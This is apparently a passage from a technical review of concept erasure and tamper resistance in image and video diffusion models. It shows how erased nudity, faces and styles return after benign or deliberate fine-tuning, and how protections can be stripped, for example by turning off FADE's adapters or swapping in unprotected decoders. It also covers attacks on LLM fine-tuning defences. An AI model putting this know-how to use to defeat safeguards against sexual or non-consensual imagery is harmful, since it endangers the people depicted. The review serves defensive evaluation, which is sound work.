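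Long prompts are one reason an erased concept can reappear. Video services commonly have a language model expand a short request into a detailed description. *T2VUnlearning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that a video model could still generate a beagle after "a beagle dog" had been erased, if the prompt added that the dog was running on a grassy lawn. Its method keeps ESD's reversed target but trains on detailed prompts. It also confines the change to the part of the picture where the concept appears, and continues training the model on a related concept, such as "person" when the target is nudity, so that the model doesn't lose that too.

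On HunyuanVideo, this reduced the share of frames with nudity from 78.1 to 12.7 percent. Without the detailed prompts, the share fell only to 50.7 percent. A score for drawing ordinary objects fell slightly, from 88.6 to 87.0. When Ye and colleagues made the erasure stronger, nudity fell to 1.2 percent, but the score for ordinary objects fell to 73.5, so video models have the same trade-off. The trade-off was worse when they erased single objects from the smaller CogVideoX model. The method suppressed the target in 92.4 percent of frames, but accuracy on the nine other objects fell from 78.4 to 54.0 percent. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) similarly reports that T2VUnlearning often sacrifices image quality.

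They also erased the faces of five public figures, one at a time. On HunyuanVideo, average similarity to the erased person fell from 0.41 to 0.17, while similarity for the others stayed at 0.38. The results varied a lot between people, and Joe Biden's score fell only from 0.40 to 0.30.

VideoEraser leaves the model's weights unchanged. It finds the words in a prompt most likely to trigger the unwanted concept, adjusts their encodings, and steers each generation step away from the concept. It works with five video models, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report 46 percent less unwanted content on average than with earlier methods. A host could add it to a service without retraining the model, but someone running an open-weight model at home could leave it out, as with any other external filter.

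Li and colleagues noticed that an object erased from a video model could be absent from most of a clip but reappear for a few frames in the middle. Averaging over frames hides this, so they also measured the gap between the worst frame and the average one. Their method, FADE, first edits the model's attention tables as UCE does, then attaches a small adapter for each concept, whose strength can vary from frame to frame. When they removed the frame-by-frame control, the average hardly changed, but the gap grew from 2.7 to 8.5 points.

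When ten kinds of object, five painters and nudity were all erased from one model, the objects were still recognisable in 4.9 percent of frames with FADE, 15.5 percent with VideoEraser and 65.7 percent with T2VUnlearning. T2VUnlearning's developers had reported far better results, but they erased one concept at a time from other models. FADE's developers ran this comparison and erased everything at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the test.

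| Video model | Method | Frames with nudity before | Frames with nudity after | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | T2VUnlearning | 78.1% | 12.7% | Ye and colleagues |
| CogVideoX-5B | T2VUnlearning | 61.8% | 16.5% | Ye and colleagues |
| CogVideoX-2B | T2VUnlearning | 57.1% | 19.7% | Ye and colleagues |
| CogVideoX-2B | FADE | 79% | 22% | Li and colleagues |
| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | VideoEraser | 84% | 42% | Li and colleagues |
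| Wan2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | FADE | 84% | 19% | Li and colleagues |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion parameters | FADE | 86% | 15% | Li and colleagues |

The two teams used different prompts, so only rows from the same team are comparable. All the remaining rates are high for a safeguard against prohibited content. They also understate the problem, because one frame is enough to make a clip prohibited. If 19 percent of all frames contain nudity, then at least 19 percent of clips do, and the share is higher unless every affected clip shows nudity throughout.

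Adversarial prompts succeeded even more often. On four published collections of them, the model edited with FADE produced nudity in 7 to 32 percent of cases, compared with 52 to 93 percent for the unedited model. If each try is independent, an attacker would need between 8 and 39 tries for a 95 percent chance of success. Li and colleagues didn't test attacks aimed at FADE's own components.

Those components are a weak point for an open-weight release. The adapters do most of the erasing, and a separate routine switches them on when a prompt resembles an erased concept. FADE also blends the original attention tables with the edited ones during generation, so the originals have to come with the model. Anyone with all the files could presumably turn off the protection without searching for special inputs or retraining anything. Li and colleagues found that training a single adapter on all the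 concepts, without the switching, erased the objects even more thoroughly, leaving them in 1.8 percent of frames. But video quality became much worse, with the score rising from 147 to 729 on a measure where lower is better.

All three methods start from a written prompt, so they may have little effect on an image-to-video model that takes its subject from a photograph.

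## Does erasure survive ordinary fine-tuning?

Many people fine-tune image models for harmless reasons, such as teaching a model to draw their dog or to match a company's house style. This can bring back content the developer erased, even though they aren't trying to restore it and may not know it was erased.

### Concept resurgence

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) named this effect *concept resurgence*. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each edited model on pictures that left out the erased concept. In one test they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on a random set of other celebrities. In another they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on other objects. They also tried to erase "unsafe" content, defined as violence, hate, self-harm and harassment, but not nudity. The table shows how often an automatic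 classifier found the erased concept before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | Erasure ruined the model |
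| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

For several methods, fine-tuning reversed the erasure almost completely. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, just 20 training steps on 250 pictures were enough to cause some resurgence. Erased concepts could also appear unprompted; one model drew a car, the erased concept, when asked for an aeroplane.

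Fine-tuning hardly changed the results for UCE, which edits the weights that process the prompt. UCE had erased little unsafe content to begin with, so that result says little about whether erasure lasts. It had worked almost perfectly on celebrities, and it still did after fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that this is because UCE maps a name directly onto something general, such as "a person", which suits concepts tied to particular words.

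This doesn't mean that UCE removed the model's knowledge of the celebrities, since Lu and colleagues' probes suggest that it leaves most of the knowledge it targets in place. Such an edit can still survive harmless fine-tuning that doesn't disturb it.

Pictures of other celebrities are still fairly closely related to the erased ones. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested a more distant subject, erasing nudity with ESD and then fine-tuning on pictures of Pokémon. When they stored the erasure in one adapter and fine-tuned with another, the share of pictures with nudity rose from 0.74 to 5.78 percent. By the security-game formula, that cuts the number of tries needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one such picture from 404 to 51. When the erasure had changed the model's full weights, the share rose much less, from 1.80 to 2.28 percent with an adapter and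 to 2.88 percent with full fine-tuning.

### Why harmless pictures can undo an edit

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain resurgence with a simplified, linear diffusion model. Erasure clears the weights along the directions that the model used for the concept. Fine-tuning then moves the weights along whatever directions help with the new pictures. Unless these are exactly perpendicular to the cleared directions, some of the movement is along the cleared directions too. For example, in a model with two weights, if the concept used the direction (1, 0) and fine-tuning moves along (0.6, 0.8), every move of length 1 shifts the weights by 0.6 along the concept's direction.

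They prove that the part of the training signal that falls in the cleared directions is at least

2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

where α is the share of the picture that remains under the noise and γ measures the overlap. A second result says that even a weak signal can move the weights a long way in directions where the training pictures vary little, because little there holds the weights in place.

The proof is weaker than the paper's claim that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable. γ is the *smallest* overlap between any fine-tuning direction and the concept, so the bound drops to zero if even one direction is at right angles to the concept. The bound also doesn't distinguish a shift that restores the concept from one that distorts it further, and real networks aren't linear.

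Kim and colleagues have more direct evidence. They saved pictures throughout fine-tuning and saw nudity return early, before the model had picked up the cartoon style. They then took the weight changes from fine-tuning on the Pokémon pictures and subtracted them from the original, unedited model, which made it somewhat less likely to draw nudity. The weight changes apparently contained the reverse of the erasure as well as the cartoon style.

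One likely reason ordinary fine-tuning weakens erasure is that erasure makes the model worse at ordinary denoising, and further training repairs that damage. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of eleven erasure methods, found that fine-tuning improved the quality score of every edited model. But the method with the largest improvement wasn't the one that lost the most safety, so repair can't be the only reason.

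Because the pictures improve, users have no reason to suspect that anything went wrong. A company that sells fine-tuning can't prevent the problem by screening the pictures its customers train on, since those are harmless, so it would have to test each model again after fine-tuning.

### Was the concept dormant?

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, asked whether erasure removes an ability or only suppresses it. They retrained edited models on purpose to restore what ESD and UCE had erased, so their experiment doesn't measure accidental recovery. They tested ten objects and five artists' styles, but not nudity. The object results were:

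| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After personalisation on the concept | After training that reverses ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 46.98% | 76.68% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 58.25% | 48.80% |

In a timed test with one object, each kind of retraining took less than seven minutes on a consumer graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts had survived in the models. But personalisation trains the model on pictures of the concept, so a model that had lost it might have relearned it about as easily, just as Creţu and colleagues' model learned a new character. The reverse training appears to take its targets from the unerased model, which would also supply the concept. Without a comparison model that had never learned the concepts, the experiment shows that they can be restored quickly, but not that they had survived.

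Accidental recovery of an erased concept is better evidence than deliberate recovery that the model retained the concept. Pokémon pictures can't teach a model what a naked person looks like, so a model that generates nudity again after fine-tuning on them must have retained that knowledge after erasure.

### Four pictures of a dog

The most recent comparison, *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), used very mild fine-tuning. The researchers erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then taught each edited model to draw one particular dog, using four pictures and 200 training steps. They did this with LoRA and with two personalisation methods, DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion. The table shows how often ordinary prompts then produced nudity.

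| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 70% | 81% |
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| SPM | 44% | 58% | 52% | 60% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

Co-Erasing, which uses pictures of the concept as well as words to erase it, appears very effective before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning the model on four pictures of dogs reduces the number of tries needed to produce the erased concept from 149 to nine. With adversarially optimised prompts, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 12 percent to as much as 84 percent.

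UCE's nudity rate roughly doubled after fine-tuning, although the method had held up well on celebrities. This fits the idea that UCE works for concepts tied to a name, which nudity isn't. Narrower concepts, such as guns and Van Gogh's style, came back less. For guns, ESD's rate rose from 2 percent to between 6 and 24 percent, and UCE's rose from 8 percent to between 10 and 14 percent. For Van Gogh's style, neither method exceeded 10 percent with ordinary prompts.

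The absolute rates for nudity are probably too high, because the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies. Most of the published rates are multiples of 2 percent, which suggests about 50 prompts per test. Differences of a few points could therefore easily be chance, but the jumps for Forget-Me-Not, UCE and Co-Erasing are too large to be chance.

The fine-tuning data also matters. When Alam and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures with Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi captions, nine of the eleven methods did worse on average than with general English data. RECE, MACE and UCE, which all edit the prompt-reading tables directly, were the most stable on the captions in these four languages. Alam and colleagues report similar failures in the newer SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Their robustness scores are hard to convert into rates. The printed formula gives 0.5 to a model whose safety hasn't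 changed, yet they treat scores near 1 as stable, so the rankings are more useful than the scores.

### Simulating the fine-tuning in advance

ResAlign, from Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, prepares the model for what users will do to it. In outline, the developer:

1. takes the partly erased model and simulates a user's fine-tuning;
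2. measures how much unwanted content the fine-tuned copy produces;
3. works out how to change the *starting* weights so that the same fine-tuning would restore less, and makes that change;
4. repeats this with other kinds of fine-tuning.

The third step is difficult because the developer has to trace the effect of the starting weights through a whole training run. ResAlign uses a mathematical shortcut called a Moreau envelope, which treats the fine-tuned weights *v* as the solution to a single problem:

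minimise: fine-tuning loss(*v*) + ‖*v* − *θ*‖² / 2λ

Here *θ* is the starting weights, and λ controls how far fine-tuning can move from them. Calculus then shows how a small change in *θ* affects *v*, without needing a record of every training step.

In the dog test, ResAlign's rate for nudity hardly changed, but it started at 12 percent, or about 24 tries. Under the two kinds of adversarial prompts, its rate went from 38 percent to at most 40, and from 10 percent to at most 20. These figures come from the developers of a rival method. They also point out that ResAlign prepares models for representative kinds of fine-tuning and may work less well against others. When they used two less common fine-tuning techniques on a model with guns erased, its rate under ordinary prompts rose from 4 percent to 12 percent with one and 14 percent with the other.

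### Blocking the directions that revive a concept

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start with a model from which someone has already erased a concept, and harden it in about six minutes:

1. The developer chooses concepts that *look* like the erased one. For a golf ball, these include pearls, marbles and eggs.
2. The model processes prompts for these concepts while the developer records the input to each layer. The developer then finds the main directions in which these inputs vary.
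3. The developer trains the model for another 100 steps, usually continuing the erasure, but subtracts from each update the part that lies along those directions. If (1, 0) is a blocked direction, an update of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8).

The paper says that this guarantees that later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure, and in places it describes the constraint as applying to the fine-tuning itself. But the published algorithm constrains only the developer's own 100 steps. If the guarantee depends on constraining later updates, someone has to enforce the constraint. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers could, because it runs the training. Once the weights are public, nobody can, because users would have to add the constraint to their own training software, and all they would gain is a safeguard they may not know about.

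The hardening may still help without any enforcement. Training changes a layer's weights only along directions that appear in that layer's inputs. If the extra erasure lies outside the directions that similar-looking pictures produce, later training on such pictures should leave it mostly intact. This resistance isn't guaranteed, because other pictures will produce other directions.

Aladawi and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with one style, Van Gogh's, and one object, a golf ball. They didn't test nudity. Their test, taken from *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George, Dasaraju and colleagues, 2025), fine-tunes the model on ten concepts in turn, starting with those closest to the erased one. After erasure with ESD-u, Van Gogh's style returned in up to 71.4 percent of pictures without hardening and 28.6 percent with it. Aladawi and colleagues call this complete protection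 because they had set the threshold for revival at 30 percent, but at 28.6 percent, a user who tries nine times has about a 95 percent chance of getting the style at least once. For the golf ball, hardening lowered the peak from 75 to 40 percent. After erasure with ESD-x, hardening didn't delay the golf ball's return at all.

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a slower method that also simulates later training. In the same comparison, the method did better on the golf ball (22.5 percent) and worse on Van Gogh (35.2 percent).

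Kim and colleagues' own remedy has a similar enforcement problem. They keep the erasure in a separate adapter, detach it before fine-tuning so that the model has nothing to unlearn, and reattach it afterwards. A hosted service can enforce this procedure, but anyone who has the weights can leave the adapter off.

### Leaving stable attention heads unchanged

SHACE, the method that Li, Xiong and colleagues propose, needs no cooperation from users. It relies on differences between *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. The researchers found that fine-tuning changes some heads much less than others. One might expect these stable heads to be the safest place to store an erasure. But when the researchers fine-tuned erased models, the outputs of these heads ended up closer to the original model's than those of other heads did. They concluded that the erasure should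 go elsewhere:

1. The developer fine-tunes the *original* model on harmless subjects, such as a cat or a backpack, with several methods.
2. For each head, the developer measures whether the main directions of its output stay the same and whether the output stays equally strong. A head's score depends heavily on its worst results.
3. The developer selects the 30 most stable heads.
4. The developer erases the concept with a target like ESD's, but freezes the weights of those 30 heads, so the other weights have to absorb the change.

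With SHACE, ordinary prompts produced nudity at most 6 percent of the time after fine-tuning. At that rate, a user would need 49 tries for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one nude result. Adversarial prompts were more successful. One kind produced nudity 14 percent of the time before fine-tuning and up to 32 percent afterwards, which reduces the number of tries to eight. For guns and Van Gogh's style, the highest rate with ordinary prompts after fine-tuning was 6 percent. Tripling the length of the fine-tuning raised the rate for guns only to 8 percent.

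The researchers' own comparisons cast some doubt on their explanation, because freezing part of the network seems to matter more for persistence than which part is frozen. With no heads frozen, the rate for guns rose from 0 to 34 percent after fine-tuning. Freezing the 30 stable heads kept it to 6 percent, but freezing 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones kept it to 4. Choosing stable heads did help against adversarial prompts, where the rate after fine-tuning was 16 percent, compared with 42 for random heads and 38 for the least stable. But most of that gap already existed before fine-tuning.

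SHACE's tests covered three versions of Stable Diffusion, all built on the older U-Net design. After erasing nudity, the researchers fine-tuned only on the dog pictures. They used pictures of a person only after erasing guns. Personalising a model on a person after erasing nudity would be a much more relevant test for non-consensual imagery, and I would expect more of the erased nudity to return because the new pictures show a human body.

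Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE, like other existing erasure methods, cannot guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone trains the model on that concept.

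## Can a released model resist deliberate retraining?

Training a model to draw a user's dog may restore an erased concept by accident, but a safeguard for an open-weight model has to withstand people who restore the concept deliberately. They can train the model on pictures of the concept and, if that fails, train for longer, find more pictures or try another method. Since 2022, researchers have tried to build tamper resistance into a model's weights before release, usually by simulating an adversary's retraining while they train the model.

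### The defender's problem

The developer moves first by releasing some set of weights, θ. The adversary then picks the most effective adaptation, *f*, from the set *F* of everything they can afford to try. The developer's problem is therefore:

choose θ to minimise: the largest value of harm(*f*(θ)) for any *f* in *F*

subject to: usefulness(θ) ≥ usefulness(θ₀) − ε

Here harm(*f*(θ)) measures how well the adapted model produces prohibited content, θ₀ is the original weights, and ε is the loss of usefulness the developer will accept. This is a two-level optimisation because, for every θ under consideration, the developer has to solve, at least roughly, the training problem of finding the adversary's best *f*.

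Suppose one version of a model produces the prohibited content in 1 percent of attempts as released and 80 percent after the most effective fine-tuning, while another version goes from 5 percent to 10 percent. A developer who tests only with prompts will release the first version, but the second is the better solution to the two-level problem. In the security game, the developer is trying to increase t1, the time it takes to adapt the model.

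Usefulness should include how well people can fine-tune the model for permitted purposes, since that is a major reason they download open-weight models. A developer could easily make a model resist all retraining by making it bad at learning anything.

### From self-destructing models to IMMA

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to make harmful adaptation so expensive that an adversary "would rather start from scratch", which is close to the strict meaning of "incapable". To measure this, they fine-tuned the released model and a randomly initialised one on the same small set of examples, and gave the adversary the same number of attempts with each:

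adversary's advantage = best score with the released model − best score with the random model

If this value is zero or less, the released model's earlier training doesn't help the adversary. The paper also defines a version that compares the computation needed to reach a given score, but leaves it for later work.

In each round of the method, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task and measures how well the copy does it. The developer then changes the original model's weights so that the same fine-tuning would have worked less well, while also training on a permitted task to keep the model useful.

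Henderson and colleagues tried this on a language model. They blocked it from learning to identify the gender of a person described in a biography, while preserving its ability to identify the person's profession. An adversary with 50 attempts at each fine-tuning run did about as well with the blocked model as with a random one. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to block the model, even though the adversary could use up to 1,000. When the researchers removed the information without simulating any fine-tuning, the adversary recovered it as well as if they had done nothing. But the model was very small and the task was simple, and the researchers warned against over-confidence.

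*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) applied the idea to image models. The method simulates fine-tuning on the unwanted concept one step at a time. After each step, it changes the model's cross-attention weights to make the fine-tuned version worse at drawing the concept. Zheng and Yeh started with copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with one of ten objects erased by ESD, then retrained each copy on 20 pictures of the erased object.

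Without IMMA, this retraining raised the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object from 1.3 to 45.5 percent. With IMMA, the share after retraining was 2.2 percent. By the security-game formula, IMMA therefore raises the number of tries from 5 to 135. But recognition of the other objects fell from 70.6 to 49.3 percent. The worst case was the garbage truck, where recognition of other objects fell from 63.8 to 25.5 percent and the truck still returned in 7.6 percent of pictures.

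IMMA did less well with nudity. After retraining on 50 explicit pictures, the erased model without IMMA produced about 40 percent as much nudity as the original Stable Diffusion, and the erased model with IMMA produced about 20 percent as much.

Zheng and Yeh also tried to stop people from personalising a model on particular objects. IMMA reduced the resemblance DreamBooth achieved by an average of 2 percent on one measure and 12 percent on another. For two of the ten objects, the hardened model produced a closer likeness than the unhardened one. This would be poor protection for a person's face. The developer would also need pictures of that person before releasing the model, which rules out protecting most potential victims.

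### Making harmful training backfire

A model relearns nudity faster if it still knows about related things, such as skin. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* turns this connection against the adversary, by arranging the weights so that training on the erased concept damages the related ones. For a short simulated fine-tuning run, the developer approximately minimises

−*L* + τ‖*g*‖² + τζ (*g* · *h*)

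where *L* is the model's error on the erased concept, *g* is the gradient of that error (the direction in which it rises fastest), and *h* is the gradient of the error on related, permitted concepts. τ is the size of the fine-tuning step, and ζ sets the weight of the last term. The first term keeps the error on the erased concept high. The second makes the slope shallow, so each step of relearning gains less. The third pushes the two gradients in opposing directions.

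For example, let *g* be (1, 0) and *h* be (−0.6, 0.8). An adversary who moves the weights by (−0.1, 0) reduces the error on the erased concept by 0.1 but increases the error on the related concepts by 0.06.

The researchers added this hardening to several erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the models on harmful pictures. The table shows how often the models produced nudity without and with the hardening.

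| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After 50 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3% | 19.0% | 34.5% |
| ESD-u, hardened | 0.0% | 8.5% | 26.1% |
| ESD on all weights | 6.3% | 32.4% | 55.6% |
| ESD on all weights, hardened | 0.0% | 2.1% | 33.1% |
| SDD | 1.4% | 33.1% | 54.2% |
| SDD, hardened | 0.0% | 20.4% | 48.6% |
| RECE | 4.9% | 16.2% | 22.5% |
| RECE, hardened | 4.2% | 7.0% | 13.4% |

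The hardening helped in every row, but mostly by delaying the return of nudity. With ESD on all weights, it lowered the nudity rate after 50 steps of fine-tuning to 2.1 percent, but after 300 steps the rate was 33.1 percent, high enough that eight tries would very likely produce a nude image. The self-destruction also wore off. After one step of harmful fine-tuning, one hardened model drew nothing human when asked for a "woman", but within a dozen steps it was drawing women again, although badly.

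Hardening had little effect on image quality for ordinary users. Before any fine-tuning, the hardened models' image quality scores were within three points of those of models that had undergone erasure alone.

### GIFT

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, tried to avoid IMMA's damage to permitted concepts. Their method also has two levels, but neither simulates an adversary. It alternates between:

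1. ordinary training on permitted pictures, which can change any weight in the denoising network;
2. a hardening step on harmful pictures, which changes only the cross-attention weights.

The hardening step increases the model's error on harmful pictures, much as gradient ascent does. It also pushes the activity of each internal layer towards random noise when the model processes such a picture. Abdalla and colleagues added this second part because the network calculates its output from its internal layers, so those layers contain at least as much information about the picture as the output does. A model can give useless outputs while its layers still represent the concept in detail, and fine-tuning then only has to reconnect the layers to the output. Randomizing the layers' activity should leave less information for fine-tuning to recover.

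The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and covered 26 objects, ten artists' styles and sexual content, one concept at a time. The adversary retrained the model mostly with DreamBooth, and with LoRA in a further test, using pictures that the developer hadn't used for hardening.

GIFT blocked the relearning of objects somewhat less thoroughly than IMMA, but it preserved much more of the model's ability to learn and draw permitted things. A model whose Van Gogh style had been erased with ESD recovered it within 100 steps of fine-tuning, while the GIFT model produced nothing in the style for about 600 steps. After that, the GIFT model began to reproduce the pictures in the fine-tuning set, but it still couldn't paint a new subject, such as a cat, in that style. An adversary gains very little from copies of pictures they already have.

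The results for sexual content are harder to judge. After 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the GIFT model produced noisy or broken pictures, and it could still learn a permitted concept. But the main evidence is a set of sample pictures, which doesn't give a success rate. The adversary also had very little to train on, because the researchers split only 40 explicit pictures between the developer and the adversary.

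### Patronus

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*, put a safeguard in two parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the denoising network and the decoder.

They first retrained the decoder to expand ordinary latents normally but turn the latents of explicit pictures into a blank image. The decoder thus works like an output filter that users can't simply switch off, because they need a decoder to see any picture. The prompt's wording doesn't matter, since the decoder never receives it. Separately, they trained the denoising network to give useless predictions for explicit pictures.

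They then hardened both parts against retraining:

1. The developer picks a fine-tuning recipe at random from a prepared collection.
2. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the part on explicit pictures for 20 steps, checking how far it has recovered.
3. The developer changes the original weights so that the copy would have recovered less.
4. The developer also trains on ordinary pictures, with an automatic rule balancing the two goals.

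As released, the model resisted adversarial prompts very well. Human judges found unsafe pictures for only 1 to 3 percent of the prompts in three collections, even with five attempts per prompt, compared with 40 to 85 percent for the unprotected model.

When Li and colleagues retrained the denoising network on 200 explicit pictures, ESD's protection failed after about two training steps. SafeGen, another method of suppressing sexual content, failed after about ten. The model protected by Patronus still produced blank or broken pictures after 500 steps. In stress tests, it occasionally produced unsafe pictures once the adversary used more than 2,000 pictures and 500 steps. Li and colleagues put this at ten times the data and 25 times the computation needed to defeat earlier defences.

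The safeguard barely affected the quality of ordinary images. The modified model's FID score was 23.6, compared with 23.4 for the original (lower is better), and the safeguard interfered with about 1 percent of harmless prompts. These tests measured the images the model generates, not how well people can still fine-tune it for harmless purposes.

Li and colleagues also considered an adversary who had already defeated one of the two protected parts and was retraining the other. The decoder's error on explicit pictures stayed at least six times as high as the original decoder's under all the kinds of training they tried. The denoising network resisted retraining less well, and with some kinds of training its error came close to the original model's.

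A factor of 25 is large compared with what other defences have achieved, but it falls far short of the strict standard. Creţu and colleagues' fine-tuning took 16 minutes on one graphics processor. Twenty-five times that is under seven hours, whereas their example of a secure model would take 20 years to break. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but no plausible adjustment would close that gap.

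### Protecting photographs inside the model

The methods so far try to stop a model from generating a kind of content, but a different approach may be more relevant to sexual images of real people, where the user supplies a photograph. Before posting a picture, people can add an almost invisible pattern that disrupts AI editing. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, trained a model's autoencoder to recognise such a pattern and replace the picture with a meaningless high-contrast image. They then tested whether someone with the weights could remove this behaviour by further training.

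They compared three versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The first had only the protective training. The second was also trained against a short simulated attack of three to five steps. For the third, they ran a much longer simulated attack once per training round, recorded how far it had moved the weights, and started the short simulations from there.

| Version | Protection before attack | Protection after 20 rounds of attack | Fidelity for ordinary pictures |
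|---|---|---|---|
| Protective training only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

The protection score measures how different an edit of the protected picture looks from the same edit of the unprotected one. A model with no special training scores 0.225, so the first two versions had lost all their protection after a single round.

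The short simulations were useless because they prepared the developer only for small changes to the encoder's weights, which a real attack exceeds almost immediately. After ten rounds, the real attack had moved the weights more than 20 times as far as a short simulation does, but less than twice as far as the long one.

The long simulation reduced the quality of reproduced ordinary pictures from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels, which means that the squared error more than tripled. In a repeat run, the protection score after the attack was 0.495 instead of 0.622, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Kang and colleagues tested one attack, on one part of the autoencoder, using paintings instead of photographs of people. They describe the result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". The method can protect only photographs that people treat before posting, so untreated pictures already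 online remain usable.

There appears to be no published test of a tamper-resistant video model. Recent work on video protects footage rather than the model. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) explains that protective patterns designed for single images are not enough to stop someone from fine-tuning a video model on a clip, because the autoencoder compresses the whole clip together. *ChronoLock* (2026), which also protects footage, describes unauthorised fine-tuning of text-to-video models as feasible and "increasingly lightweight".

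In principle, the image methods could also work on video models, since these too have decoders and attention layers that process the prompt. But simulating fine-tuning would take far more computation on clips than on still images, and if Kang and colleagues' result holds generally, developers can't reduce that computation much by keeping the simulations short.

### The same idea in language models

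Two well-known defences for language models closely resemble the image methods. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model still prefers to refuse. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) presents SEAM, which makes harmful training backfire in the same way as meta-unlearning, by pushing the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks in opposing directions.

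SEAM's side effects were small. Average performance on four general tests fell from 51.6 to 50.8 percent, and fine-tuning for harmless tasks worked about as well as before. TAR's developers reported that it was the first method to withstand their own rigorous attacks, and concluded that progress on the problem was "tractable".

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested both defences against simple, well-known attacks of a kind neither was designed to stop. The protected models gave harmful answers in 16 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test.

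### Attacks outside the simulation

This is a general weakness of the approach. The goal of the two-level problem is to find weights that resist every adaptation in *F*, but a developer can only train against a sample of them, with no guarantee that the weights will resist the rest.

Some defences also resist attacks the developer didn't simulate. Patronus resisted several kinds of training outside its prepared collection, and IMMA models hardened against one personalisation method also resisted another in sample pictures. GIFT doesn't simulate attacks, so it doesn't depend on a particular simulation. But in all these cases the people who designed the defence also chose the attacks, and they mostly ran them for a fixed amount of training. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tune any attack to their defence. An adversary can try other attacks, tune them to the defence, train for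 longer and keep whatever works.

Resistance to retraining doesn't imply resistance to prompting. In *Meta-Unlearning*, adversarial prompts succeeded 62.7 percent of the time against a model erased with RECE and then hardened against retraining, compared with 64.8 percent before hardening. A determined user could therefore get around the erasure without retraining that model.

A model can also score high on resistance because it is broken. One variant in Kang and colleagues' experiments counted as protected through all 20 rounds of attack, but only because it could no longer reproduce any picture properly. The same problem may partly explain IMMA's results on garbage trucks. Any claim of tamper resistance should therefore include a measurement of what the model can still do and learn.

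As with most erasure methods, a developer couldn't lawfully use IMMA, GIFT or Patronus to block CSAM directly, because all three train on examples of the harmful content. Nobody seems to have tested whether hardening a model against a lawful component of CSAM, such as adult sexual imagery, also blocks CSAM itself.

### Spare parts and older models

An adversary may be able to remove the protection without retraining the model. If the protection is in a component that is also available unprotected, such as a ready-made autoencoder, the adversary can replace the protected component with the unprotected one.

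Kang and colleagues assume that the adversary can't obtain unprotected weights for the parts they changed, because swapping those in would restore the original model without any training. The assumption is false in their own experiment, which used Stable Diffusion 2.1 only as a testbed, because that model is public. Patronus is vulnerable to the same swap. It protects two parts instead of one, so the adversary has to replace both, which restores Stable Diffusion 1.4.

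A developer could close this gap by training every part from scratch and never releasing an unprotected version. Henderson and colleagues point out that an adversary can still reset part of the network and retrain it. They consider this acceptable because the adversary loses some of the expensive original training, which is the sort of loss they want to impose.

Other people's models are a bigger problem. Whatever a developer does to a new model, the adversary's real cost is at most

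the smaller of: the cost of breaking the new model, and the cost of adapting the best unprotected model available

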